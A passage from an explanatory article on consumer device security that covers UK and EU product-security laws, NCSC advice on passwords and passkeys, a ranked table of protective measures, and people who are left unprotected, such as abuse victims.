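Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has applied to consumer devices since 29 April 2024. It covers phones, routers, cameras and most other connected products, but not most laptops and desktop computers. Manufacturers may no longer give every device the same easily guessed password. They must explain how to report a flaw and state how long the device will get security updates. Breaking the rules can cost a company up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

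These rules come from the first three of 13 guidelines that the British government published in 2018 with help from its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The ban on shared passwords would have blocked Mirai's original method of taking over cameras and routers, but it doesn't stop attacks that exploit software flaws. The law also sets no minimum support period, so a manufacturer can comply by stating that a camera will get updates for one year.

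The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes much further, but most of it doesn't apply yet. The regulation set two main dates for manufacturers:

| Date | What manufacturers must do |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it |
| 11 December 2027 | Sell products with secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws, and provide security updates, normally for at least five years |

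From December 2027, products that can reasonably install security updates automatically must do so by default, though owners can opt out. This fits Herley's argument because it moves the work from millions of users to one manufacturer. The reporting duty also covers products already on sale. The other requirements generally don't apply to products that reached the market before December 2027, so a router sold in November 2027 could stay in someone's home for another decade without meeting them.

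The NCSC's voluntary advice to the public recommends a strong, separate password for email, two-step verification, updates and backups, and suggests saving passwords in the browser. An exploit that reads the browser's files might expose those passwords, but saving them lets people use a different one for every site, which limits the damage from leaked passwords, a much more common problem. In January 2025 the NCSC also backed passkeys as the future of signing in, while acknowledging that people could still have trouble if they lost a device or moved to another brand.

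### The most useful measures for an ordinary person

The ranking below is a judgement about how much protection each measure gives for the effort. It leaves out protections that need no action from the owner, such as sandboxes and memory checks.

| Rank | Measure | Stage it interrupts | Effort | What it leaves open |
|---:|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leave automatic updates on | Exploit | Almost none | Flaws without a released fix |
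| 2 | Use a passkey for email and other important accounts | Use of stolen logins | A few minutes per account | Copied cookies and password fallbacks |
| 3 | Keep a backup with older versions of files | Extortion | Up to an hour, sometimes a monthly fee | Threats to publish |
| 4 | Move wallet recovery words and other sensitive records off the phone | Theft and extortion | About an hour | Messages, and copies that others hold |
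| 5 | Turn on a strict mode | Exploit | A minute, then some lasting inconvenience | Deception and company breaches |

If an iPhone no longer gets updates, the first measure isn't available, so Lockdown Mode should move to the top. Someone with a lot of cryptocurrency should probably start with the recovery words.

### People these measures don't reach

The best protections come with new hardware. A person who can't afford an iPhone 17 can't get Apple's tag checks, and the teacher's old computer may lack the security chip where Chrome stores the key that protects a session. Ackerman and colleagues say Google is exploring a version that stores the key in software. That version would work on more computers, but malware could probably copy the key more easily.

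Other people don't control their own devices. An employer or school may choose a laptop's settings, and a parent may own a child's phone. Someone who relies on an unusual accessibility app might have to choose between using the phone comfortably and turning on Android's strict mode.

The problem is worst for someone living with an abusive partner. A partner who knows the phone's passcode can usually sign in with its passkeys and turn off Lockdown Mode. Changing the passcode may alert the partner and endanger the victim, so domestic abuse organisations advise first making a safety plan on a device the partner can't reach.
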